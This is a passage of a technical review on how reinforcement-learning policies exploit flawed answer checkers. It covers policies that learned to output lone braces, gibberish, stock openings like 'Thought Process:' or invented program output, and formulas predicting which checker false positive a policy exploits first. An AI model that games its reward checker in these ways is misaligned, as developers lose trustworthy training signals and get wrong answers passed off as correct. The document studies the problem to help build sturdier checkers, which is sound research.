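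Froger and colleagues compared their combined checker with a language model judging alone, on 450 attempts that people had labelled. The combined checker had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, against 0.53 and 0.83 for the model alone. Together with the published agreement rates, these figures imply an FPR of about 0.5% for the combined checker and about 33% for the model. Froger and colleagues offer the checker for use in RLVR, but these scores come from a fixed set of attempts, not from training. The design also suits tasks with rigid fields better than it suits mathematics. In mathematics, requiring both parts to accept an answer would bring back the false negatives that developers add a language model to avoid.

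### Five checkers on the same training data

Huang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR. Each step used 1,024 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. They set the penalty for drifting from the reference model to zero, removing a constraint that could otherwise have kept the policy's outputs close to ordinary text. A run took about three days on 32 H100 GPUs.

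The trained policies were tested on six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and the reported results are from the best checkpoint of each run. The precision and recall below are static scores for the whole checker on responses to DeepScaleR problems.

| Checker in training | Precision | Recall | Average score | AIME 2024 | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 41.0 | 0.3 | – |
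| Math-Verify alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 | 15.3 | No |
| With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 | 20.4 | No |
| With the same model, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 | 17.8 | From about step 450 |
| With General-Verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 | 18.4 | No |
| With xVerify-3B | 99.2% | 97.7% | – | 21.7 | No |

The untrained second-stage model gave the best average, 57.3 against 55.0 for the rules alone, and added 25.7% to the training time. The run with rules alone did not catch up when it trained for longer. An earlier project, SimpleRL-Zoo, trained the same base model on easier problems with about a tenth as much data and reached 53.2. Moving to the larger, harder dataset therefore added about 1.8 points with rules, less than the 2.3 points from adding a language model to the checker, although other settings may have differed between the two projects.

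The average gain of 2.3 points was uneven across benchmarks. AIME 2024 rose by 5.1 points and Minerva Math by 3.7, together accounting for nearly two thirds of the total gain. GSM8K and OlympiadBench rose by half a point or less. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a few of them can move the score even when each problem's result is averaged over 32 attempts. Huang and colleagues report one run per checker, so how much the average would vary between runs is unknown.

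A second comparison makes chance a less likely explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite results from the work on TinyV, the small model that recovers wrongly rejected answers. The policy scored 51.82 when the false negatives stayed in the reward and 54.46 when TinyV corrected them. In both comparisons, the policy did better with a checker that accepted more correct answers. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, it did better even though the FPR had roughly tripled.

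### The run that ended in brackets and gibberish

With the fine-tuned checker, training looked normal for about 450 steps, and then the training reward surged. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the policy's responses to 1,000 sampled training prompts. These judgments gave an oracle reward, which diverged from the training reward and fell steeply towards the end. Benchmark accuracy also collapsed.

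The policy had found two kinds of wrong answer that the checker accepted: a single character, such as an opening brace, and a long string of meaningless text. The oracle reward fell, which could happen only if such responses were replacing correct ones, so neither kind was rare by the end of training.

The table doesn't show this collapse because the score of 55.6 comes from the run's best checkpoint. Huang and colleagues could find that checkpoint because they had benchmarks and an oracle. A developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the run was improving and might have kept the last checkpoint, which was much worse.

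Static accuracy did not predict the problem in training. Fine-tuning had improved the second-stage model's precision and recall on answers that the rules rejected. For the combined checker, recall rose by 0.5 points and precision fell by 0.3 points. Differences this small would not normally stop anyone from choosing the fine-tuned model.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning because the prompts also differed. The untrained model's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, with a random string as an example. The fine-tuned model's prompt included the question but not this instruction, which might have blocked at least the gibberish. The prompt is probably not the whole explanation, since Huang and colleagues say they gave every trained checker the question, and the policy trained with General-Verifier did not collapse.

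### The same pattern on other data

Huang and colleagues repeated three of the runs on Skywork-OR1 and on the science questions in WebInstruct-Verified. They used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to test the policies trained on WebInstruct-Verified.

| Training data | Rules alone | With General-Verifier | With the fine-tuned model | Rewards diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
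| DeepScaleR | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | About step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | About step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | About step 200 |

The policy exploited the fine-tuned checker on all three datasets and General-Verifier on none. A difference that repeats across three datasets is less likely to be due to chance than one seen in a single pair of runs.

On Skywork-OR1, the exploited run's best checkpoint scored 3.2 points below the run that used only rules, so choosing a checkpoint from before the collapse would not have matched the better runs. The exploited run may have learned more slowly from the start, or it may have stopped improving at about step 400 while the others continued to step 700. The published averages are not enough to tell which.

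The science run did worst. After about 200 steps, the gap between training reward and oracle reward grew to roughly 0.2, and the policy scored 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below its score of 36.4 before training.

General-Verifier's advantage over the rules was also largest on GPQA-Diamond, at 3.6 points. This fits the static results, where the rules missed more correct answers on this dataset, so a language model could recover more of them. But GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so 3.6 points is about seven answers. General-Verifier did better than the rules on all three datasets, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

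### A stable run with a discriminative checker

When Huang and colleagues used the discriminative checker xVerify-3B as the second stage on DeepScaleR, the training reward and the oracle reward differed by at most 0.004 at every checkpoint they list. The AIME 2024 score rose from 6.9 at step 50 to 21.7 at step 550 and did not collapse late in training.

They describe this score as equal to or better than those of the other checkers, but it is weak evidence that training with xVerify improves on the untrained model, which scored 20.4. During the xVerify run, the AIME score fell from 18.6 at step 300 to 16.2 at step 400 before recovering, so swings of two or three points between checkpoints are normal. Scores on the other five benchmarks are missing for this run.

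The xVerify run also ended only about 100 steps after the fine-tuned checker's run had begun to diverge. It shows that a policy can train against xVerify for 550 steps without exploiting it, which is useful to know for a developer choosing among existing models. It can't show that xVerify's discriminative design was the reason the policy didn't exploit it, because xVerify also differs from the exploited checker in size and training data.

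### A judge with no rules in front of it

Zhao and colleagues observed a more complete collapse in a run where a language model judged every response. The policy was again Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, ten times its size. They trained the policy with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, on 30,000 questions from a general instruction dataset, with four responses to each.

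During training, response length fell sharply to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy's divergence from its starting model surged despite a small penalty for such drift. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." In all, thirteen such openings made up more than 99% of its output.

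The judge rated about 90% of these responses correct. Its high accuracy on VerifyBench would have given a developer good reason to choose it.

Zhao and colleagues show that a policy can discover, without help, outputs that the judge wrongly accepts, and abandon the task to produce them. They do not show how often this happens with the same judge. They did not set out to compare checkers, and although they show the curves of a run that did not collapse beside those of the run that did, they give few details of the run that did not.

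Whether training collapses can depend on the random seed. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a policy on the MATH dataset with ten random seeds, against a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict. Five runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs that became locked in within about 170 steps. Someone who trained with only one seed would have had an even chance of concluding that the judge was safe.

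### Judges that predict whether code passes its tests

Code makes a useful comparison because running the tests shows whether a language model judge was right. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. In most runs, they computed the reward by running the tests. In two others, a language model read the code and tests and predicted which tests would pass, and the reward was the share it predicted would pass. They evaluated every policy on 90 other problems by running their tests.

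| Reward in training | Best validation reward | Final validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Predictions by Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Predictions by Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Executed tests (average of four runs) | 0.900 | 0.884 |

The policy improved 93% as much with the 30-billion-parameter judge as with executed tests, and about half as much with the 4-billion-parameter judge. The run with the smaller judge peaked at step 39 and then declined, while the judge's reward kept rising.

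The smaller judge's shortfall is much too large to be ordinary variation between runs, since the best rewards of the four runs with executed tests had a standard deviation of only 0.010. The larger judge's shortfall of 0.029 is less certain because each judge had just one run.

Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passes in their own policy's output, but the smaller judge had lower precision. Plesner and colleagues caution against concluding that false positives caused the difference, because a policy that gets worse lowers its own judge's precision. Comparing the judges themselves would require running both on the same set of programs.

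They also do not claim that the policy exploited the smaller judge. Exploitation would raise the judge's reward while the true reward fell, but the judge's reward came from training problems and the true reward from validation problems. Nobody has reported a specific trick in this policy's code like the lone braces in Huang and colleagues' run.

### Judges with a rubric instead of a reference answer

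Many tasks have no single correct answer. For a medical question, a developer might write a rubric (a list of criteria that a good response should meet) and have a language model decide which criteria the response satisfies. A false positive is then a criterion that the model marks as met when it isn't.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained policies against either a weaker or a stronger judge on medical and scientific tasks, then evaluated them with a panel of three frontier models from different families. With weak judges, the training reward rose substantially, but the gains did not carry over to the panel's evaluations. The policy exploited the judge more as training went on.

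The wrongly credited criteria fell into a few recurring types. Suppose a criterion requires the response to tell the patient to stop taking ibuprofen and to see a doctor within a day. A weak judge may give full credit to a response that mentions only the doctor. It may also treat something implied as if it were stated, or give credit for a passage on roughly the right topic. These errors are less absurd than accepting a brace, so a developer skimming the responses would be less likely to notice them.

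Stronger judges greatly reduced this kind of exploitation but did not eliminate it, and they could not fix a rubric that left out something important. Strong judges preferred the trained policy to the base model when they used the rubric, but judges who assessed overall quality without it preferred the base model. The trained policy's responses had become more complete and included more of the listed items, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A judge that scored each criterion perfectly would still have rewarded this change, much as a perfect comparison of final answers rewards a right answer with invalid reasoning.

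### What static accuracy predicts

Checkers that differed greatly in static accuracy also tended to produce different training results. The rules had the lowest recall of the five checkers on DeepScaleR, and the policy improved when a language model accepted some of the correct answers that the rules missed. General-Verifier improved the policy more on WebInstruct-Verified, where the rules missed more correct answers.

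Smaller differences in checker accuracy predicted little about the trained policy's score, even among checkers that the policy did not exploit. General-Verifier was better than the untrained DeepSeek model at judging the DeepScaleR answers that rules had rejected, with a precision of 0.90 against 0.70 and a recall of 0.80 against 0.50. The policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 57.3. The quality of the second-stage model may have made so little difference because Math-Verify had already accepted most of the correct answers, so the model changed relatively few rewards.

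Accuracy on static test sets did not predict which checkers would be exploited in these runs, because the test sets contained almost no answers consisting only of a brace or an opening phrase. Qwen2.5-72B scored well on VerifyBench, but the policy still learned to get its approval with a single phrase. The fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter checker was also exploited, although its scores were nearly the same as those of checkers that were not.

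Testing a checker on empty answers is more relevant, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a policy will exploit the checker either. xVerify-3B accepted almost none, and training with it remained stable. General-Verifier accepted 18% of gibberish answers, yet three policies trained with it did not exploit it. The untrained DeepSeek model accepted gibberish twice as often as its fine-tuned version did, but only the policy trained with the fine-tuned version ended up writing gibberish. A high acceptance rate is a reason for caution, but it does not mean that a particular run will fail.

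Static rates can also go out of date as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers whose FPR was 32% on responses from a weak model and 83% on responses from a strong one. They point out that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much static tests understate exploitable errors. A checker that only compares a response with a reference answer should be less sensitive to the policy's strength.

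Most of the stable results come from one run each. If a checker causes a collapse in half of all runs, as the judge tested with ten seeds did, a single run will look safe half the time, and three independent runs will all look safe one time in eight. The evidence that General-Verifier is safe is therefore stronger than the evidence for xVerify-3B or the untrained DeepSeek model, but it is still weak. The collapses are more informative, because one collapse is enough to show that a policy can exploit a checker.

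The policies are also similar, and all are small by 2026 standards. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, as did Zhao and colleagues, and Plesner and colleagues used Qwen3-8B for their two runs with judges. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger policy might have exploited the untrained checker too.

The trusted verdicts came from other language models, except in the coding runs. GPT-4o accepted some empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so Huang and colleagues' oracle may have accepted some of the collapsed policy's wrong answers, which would make the true fall in correctness larger than the measured one. Their stable runs are harder to interpret, because the two rewards would still agree if xVerify-3B and GPT-4o made the same errors. The captions to the reward curves also suggest that the researchers combined GPT-4o with another checker, presumably the rules. If so, the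 oracle would also miss the rules' false positives.

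## Why some false positives slow training and others ruin it

Nobody has a full list of the wrong answers a real checker accepts, so it is hard to tell why one checker trains a policy well and another ruins it. Several research groups have therefore added known kinds of errors to a checker they trusted. Random errors mostly slowed training. Errors that depended on something the policy could learn to write sometimes did far more damage, even when the checker made few mistakes at the start.

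### Errors that strike at random

Suppose a checker's mistakes depend only on whether a response is correct, and not on its wording, length or method. Let t be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The checker rewards an incorrect response with probability FPR and a correct one with probability 1 − FNR. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid t] = \text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})\,t = \text{FPR} + J\,t$$

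GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share c of the group is correct, the expected mean is FPR + Jc, and the subtraction gives

$$(\text{FPR} + J\,t) - (\text{FPR} + J\,c) = J\,(t - c)$$

The FPR no longer appears as a separate term because false positives give every response in the group the same bonus on average, and subtracting the mean removes it. A perfect checker would leave t − c, so random errors multiply the difference between correct and incorrect responses by J. Some methods try to undo this scaling by correcting the gradient.

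A checker with an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2% has a J of 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. A checker with no false positives and an FNR of 10.4% has a J of about 0.90. These percentages match Cai and colleagues' MATH-500 counts, but those counts were not true error rates. Their language-model judge had a J of at most 0.04.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which random errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of a correct response is then J/σ higher than that of an incorrect one, where σ is the standard deviation of the checker's rewards. The table applies this formula to the two example checkers.

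| Share of rollouts that are correct | Perfect checker | J = 0.50 (mostly false positives) | J = 0.90 (false negatives only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.02 | 1.80 |
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.05 | 4.33 |

When half the rollouts are correct, the first checker preserves about half of the difference, as expected from its J. On a hard problem, it preserves less than a quarter, because its false positives make the rewards vary much more than the few correct answers alone would.

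Rad and colleagues use this result to predict the course of training. They treat the ways of answering a problem as a set of options and follow p, the total probability that the policy picks a wrong one. In the simplest version, p changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the policy only drifts by chance, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. As long as J is positive, the errors change the speed of learning and not where it ends. By their estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The formula also implies that a policy never learns a problem it always gets wrong, whatever the checker.

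In Gupta and Joshi's experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, validation accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicts. The claim that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training is harder to test, because real runs have a limited number of steps. At a J of 0.3, the trained models scored 14.6 or 16.0, depending on the mix of errors, compared with 20.8 with a clean reward. More steps might have closed that gap. However, the theory also predicts that with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, training settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so more steps might not be enough.

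Plesner and colleagues tested a wider range of error rates on their Python problems by sometimes reversing every test result in a group. Late in training, Qwen3-8B's average validation reward was 0.890 with no reversals, 0.884 when they reversed 10% of groups, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. At 50%, where J is zero, it was 0.355 and varied greatly between runs. The small losses up to 30% are uncertain by several points, but the overall pattern fits the theory.

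Other models do not follow the theory as well. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J was still 0.4. The Qwen result calls for some caution because a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from random rewards.

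### Whether a false positive costs more than a false negative

The two runs at a J of 0.3 had different mixes of errors. The one with mostly false positives scored 14.6, and the one with mostly false negatives scored 16.0. Rad and colleagues' formula may explain the difference. A checker can have a J of 0.3 because it accepts 70% of wrong answers or because it rejects 70% of correct ones. If 10% of the rollouts are correct, the advantage gap is 0.68 for the first checker and 1.76 for the second. If 90% are correct, these values are reversed.

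By this reasoning, false positives do more harm while a policy is mostly wrong, as it was in those runs, and false negatives do more harm once it is mostly right. The formula assumes large groups. In a group of eight with 10% correct, the gaps are about 0.60 and 0.76, a difference in the same direction but much smaller.

Egashira and colleagues added random errors to their arithmetic checker, and the effects differed by model. With an FPR of 50% and no false negatives, Qwen3-1.7B-Base finished at 82.2% and OLMo3-7B at 87.4%. An FNR of 50% with no false positives gives the same J, but Qwen finished slightly higher, at 84.1%, and OLMo clearly lower, at about 80%.

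Plesner and colleagues ran a larger comparison, training Qwen3-8B with 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates between 5% and 50%, nearly all of them only once. Ten pairs of runs had the same two rates swapped. The run with more false negatives scored higher in six pairs and lower in three, with one tie. The researchers prove that their design could not have detected a difference in harm between the two kinds of error, so this split is not reliable evidence that false positives are worse.

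For each group of rollouts, their program turned every pass into a fail with probability FNR and, independently, every fail into a pass with probability FPR. If only one of these happened, all the rollouts had the same reward and the group provided no training signal. If both happened, the rewards were reversed. With an FPR of 50% and an FNR of 5%, a group keeps its correct rewards 47.5% of the time, has them reversed 2.5% of the time and provides no signal 50% of the time. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages. The program also kept a penalty for responses without a code block, but this makes almost no difference here. The differences between swapped runs were therefore due to chance, and the sweep is not evidence for or against Rad and colleagues' finding.

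In Rad and colleagues' model, by contrast, errors occur independently for each response, so a false positive can give one wrong answer a higher reward than another in the same group. This independence matters even when the error rates stay the same. Plesner and colleagues compared different ways of flipping 10% of the results.

| What the program flipped | Best reward, Qwen3-8B | Best reward, GLM4-9B |
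|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in a group together | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| All results for one rollout together | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each test result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Separate errors did more harm than shared ones, although the last two rows come from only one or two runs per model. The formula for J/σ partly explains this. When the reward is yes-or-no and the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, flipping whole groups leaves 80% of the average difference between correct and incorrect responses, while flipping rollouts separately leaves about 50%.

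Real checkers probably fall somewhere between these cases, since their mistakes on the same prompt tend to be correlated. More importantly, unlike the checkers in all of these experiments, they repeat the same mistakes. For example, a program with a relative tolerance of 0.01% accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000 every time. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the policy had no pattern to learn from them.

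### Errors the policy can learn to cause

Egashira and colleagues added repeatable errors of this kind to an exact checker. The model's task was to add and subtract between three and six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the exact answers were known, they could record the true reward and both error rates at every step.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for up to 500 steps, using 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. One planted error made the checker accept any answer close enough to the correct one. Another made it accept any response that contained a particular word. In both cases, the checker still accepted every correct answer. The table gives the share of single attempts that were correct on 500 fresh problems.

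| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors lowered performance by 3 to 6 points. They are the only false positives in the table whose rate stayed fixed, because nothing the policy wrote could make them more likely.

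With the 10% tolerance, the policy learned to produce approximate sums. For the problem above, whose answer is 79.637, anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 earned full reward. By about step 50 the FPR was close to 1, so nearly every rollout passed. A group in which every rollout passes provides no training signal, so the policy had no incentive to make its rough answers exact. Accuracy stopped improving well below the level reached with the exact checker.

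Rewarding "Certainly" stalled training in the same way. The policy began its responses with "Certainly!" and then usually worked through the sum correctly. Once the word guaranteed the reward whether or not the arithmetic was right, training no longer corrected the policy's remaining mistakes.

With "python", the policy learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by supposed output, though it could have just added the word to an ordinary solution as before. It couldn't run the program, so it made up the output. In the researchers' example, it answered the sum above with −33.054. The responses that contained "python" early in training were apparently the ones that imitated code, and training reinforced the imitation along with the word.

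The stalled policies had kept more of their ability than one would infer from their single-attempt scores. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen policy trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0% of problems, against 91.0% for the one trained with the exact checker. The collapsed policy, trained on "python", solved 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training. This difference may be why alternating with a trusted checker helped stalled runs recover more easily than collapsed ones.

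The stalled policies also improved less than it appears. The 20.6% in the table comes from sampling with a lot of randomness. With less randomness, the untrained Qwen model already solved 53.3%, so a stalled score of 64% to 69% may be only a modest improvement.

Planted false negatives were much less harmful. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common LaTeX marker, the policies learned to avoid the marker and finished within half a point of those trained with the exact checker. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every response that a language-detection program classified as English. The false negative rate was nearly 1 at first, but it fell as Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the detector by repeating English words. A policy that learns to avoid false negatives still has to answer correctly to be rewarded, which is no longer true once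 a policy finds a false positive.

The results for "Certainly", "python" and near misses were similar across three random seeds and with two other training algorithms, apart from a slight late decline in one near-miss run. They also held for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the outcome depended on the starting policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already had instruction training, never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. With near misses, it did worse than the base models. Its training collapsed at every tolerance tested except 0.01%, where it stalled. Some real checkers use that tolerance, though it affects whole-number answers only when they are large.

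### What else comes with the trigger

To explain why one word stalled training and another destroyed it, Egashira and colleagues measured whether responses containing a trigger were otherwise better or worse than the rest. They call this measure conditional advantage. If S_t is the set of sampled responses that contain trigger t, and A*(y) is the advantage that response y would have with a perfect checker, then

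$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Suppose one rollout in a group of four is correct. The correct rollout has a true advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has a true advantage of −0.58. A phrase that appears in the correct rollout and one wrong rollout has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58) / 2, or about +0.58. A phrase that appears only in two of the wrong rollouts has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

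The researchers repeated the experiment with three-token phrases as triggers. They sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model and looked for phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. Of the suitable phrases, 30 had a positive conditional advantage and 119 had a negative one. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of the 30 and for each phrase in a random quarter of the 119. The four examples below show the pattern.

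| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase in correct additions |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct additions |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt and give no answer |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve the problem without the phrase |

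Phrases that tended to accompany correct work stalled training whether they were common or rare at the start. Phrases that accompanied bad work ruined the policy if they were common at the start but had almost no effect if they were rare. "Reason step by" is part of the prompt's instruction, so responses containing it were often copying the prompt. Training turned this occasional fault into the policy's only behaviour.

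Gupta and Joshi summarise their finding by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The four examples don't fit a simple product, because both phrases with a positive product finished below "let me verify", whose product is negative.

It is also unclear why the rare bad phrases faded. Egashira and colleagues attribute this to the true reward not reinforcing them, but the policy was trained on the checker's reward, and the checker accepted every response that contained the phrase. A phrase with a frequency of 5.9% would appear in about 15 of the 256 rollouts in the first step, which seems enough to learn from. Conditional advantage describes the outcomes better than it explains them. Each phrase also had only one run, and 18 runs hit a time limit before their planned 300 steps.

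A trigger did less harm when it was less reliable. When the checker accepted "python" 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not collapse permanently. The Qwen policy got worse at first, began to recover after about step 100 and reached a middling accuracy. At 50%, the policy ignored the trigger and learned almost as fast as with the exact checker.

Invented program output is almost never correct, so nearly all of its reward comes from false positives. If the trigger gets wrong answers accepted half the time, invented output earns an average reward of about 0.5, and honest arithmetic earns more once the policy solves more than half the problems with it. If the trigger works 80% of the time, honest arithmetic has to solve more than 80% of the problems to earn more. If the trigger always works, no honest method can earn more.

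### A stricter tolerance that did more harm

Egashira and colleagues also halved the tolerance for near misses by accepting them only if they were too high or, in other runs, only if they were too low. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided version. The FPR still rose to nearly 1, and the trained policies were less accurate than before, especially OLMo.

The likely reason is that a one-sided tolerance rewards biased estimates. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the policy's estimates scatter by a few units. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, estimates centred on 100 are the most likely to pass. If it accepts only 100 to 110, estimates centred on 100 fail about half the time, while estimates centred on 105 nearly always pass, so training moves the policy away from the correct answer. A developer who compared the two checkers on a fixed set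 of responses would have chosen the one-sided version, because it had the lower FPR and the same FNR.

A planted error can also depend on the response and still be hard to exploit. In another set of runs, the checker accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range. The FPR mostly stayed below 0.3, and training was only slower. But with ranges around 300 tokens, accuracy stalled at a lower level. Policies trained with the exact checker ended up writing responses of about that length anyway, so the trigger was easy to reach.

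### Wrong programs that passed weak tests

Experiments with planted errors don't show whether an ordinary checker's flaws are easy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with MBPP, the set of short Python problems that Plesner and colleagues also used. Its original tests, about three per problem, accepted some wrong programs. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 more per problem. Zhang trained one set of policies with the original tests as the reward and another with only the added tests, keeping the problems, random seeds and settings the same. Before the main runs, Zhang published the analysis plan and the largest loss that would count as harmless, 1.5 points.

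The main policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, trained on 250 problems for 400 steps, with five seeds per reward. Its training reward was 8.37 points higher with the weak tests than with the strict ones. When both groups were graded with the extra tests on 292 problems outside the training set, the policies trained with strict tests finished only 0.20 points ahead. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, which met the standard set in advance.

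The weak tests rewarded some wrong code. About 15% of the programs they accepted failed the extra tests, and this share barely changed during training (14.5% in the first quarter, 15.2% in the last). The extra tests have defects too, and after examining all 2,821 cases, Zhang judged 48% of the programs to be wrong. Longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth in the share of groups whose only accepted programs were false positives, although a modest rise for one model could have gone undetected.

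These wrong programs contained no trick that worked across problems. "Python" earned a reward on every arithmetic problem, but a program that passes three weak tests on one problem usually fails on the next. On the problem that produced false positives most persistently, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. In groups that also contained a correct program, correct and wrong programs got the same reward, so training did not favour the wrong ones. When Zhang sampled from untrained models, they already made most of the same errors, which suggests that training preserved existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

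Rad and colleagues' theory correctly predicts that these false positives would not spread, because the weak tests still accept correct programs far more often than wrong ones. But it also predicts that they would die out, and in two of the three models Zhang tested, they stayed level for the 400 steps.

Checker mistakes that a policy can't generalize from may still reduce its accuracy if there are enough of them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that replaced reference answers to math problems with the model's own wrong answers. The average score on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

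The 0.20 points in Zhang's result are also less reassuring than they seem, because neither reward improved these small models much. They gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points on the new MBPP problems and less than 2 on the others. The data do not rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the average gain. On the new problems where the weak tests were known to accept wrong programs, the main model did 1.6 points worse after training with the weak tests than with the other reward, but a second model did better with the weak tests. A larger policy might also find a trick that these models did not, such as writing code that handles only the three tested inputs.

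## Which false positive a policy exploits first

In the experiments with planted errors, each checker had one known flaw, but a real language-model checker accepts many kinds of wrong answer. Acceptance rates alone are not enough to predict which kind a policy will learn to write. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict this before training from how often the policy already produced each kind of wrong answer and how often the checker accepted it.

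### Expected rewards per step

Training can reinforce a pattern, such as a lone brace in place of an answer, only when the policy writes it and the checker accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the share of the starting policy's responses that follow a pattern its propensity, p. If the policy writes N responses per training step, the average number of rewards the pattern earns per step is its exposure:

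$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

The FPR here is the checker's rate for that particular pattern.

Suppose the policy samples N = 256 responses per step, and 3% of them are a lone brace, which the checker accepts 60% of the time. The checker then rewards the brace about 4.6 times per step (256 × 0.03 × 0.60). If another 1% of responses are just "Thought process:", which the checker accepts 90% of the time, it rewards that phrase about 2.3 times per step. The policy should exploit the brace first because it is rewarded twice as often, even though a test of the checker alone would show a higher false positive rate for "Thought process:".

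### Planting patterns in the policy

Lyu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy, and it almost never wrote such answers on its own. Even if a judge had accepted every one it wrote, the answers' exposure would have been below 0.03. The researchers therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the 14 patterns from their audit of judges.

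Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these doses across three versions of the policy, so that every pattern appeared once at each dose. A judge accepts a given pattern equally often for all three versions, so if only the judge's FPR mattered, all three should exploit the same pattern first.

They then measured the propensities by sampling 4,000 responses to hard problems and 4,000 to easy ones from each fine-tuned policy, and they recorded every exposure before training began. Each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. The 36 main runs included 24 that paired four judges with hard and easy problems, nine that tested three other judges on hard problems, and three controls with nothing planted.

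Lyu and colleagues tested the policy every ten steps by having it answer 100 separate problems twice. They counted a pattern as exploited once its wrong but accepted responses had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

### How well exposure predicted the outcome

The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest FPR in only six of those runs, the highest propensity in only two, and neither in five.

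These 12 runs began from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. Lyu and colleagues also counted results by starting policy, adding six from a later test. Exposure correctly identified the first pattern exploited for all nine policies, propensity alone for four and FPR alone for two.

Exposure has a smaller advantage over FPR alone in predicting whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all. Over the 24 runs with the first four judges, the AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one) was 0.974 for exposure and 0.937 for FPR. FPR probably does well here because many patterns have an FPR near zero, so they are easy to rule out without knowing anything about the policy.

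In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. On hard problems, it also did not exploit ten patterns above that level, but for nine of them, it exploited a pattern with a higher exposure in the same run instead.

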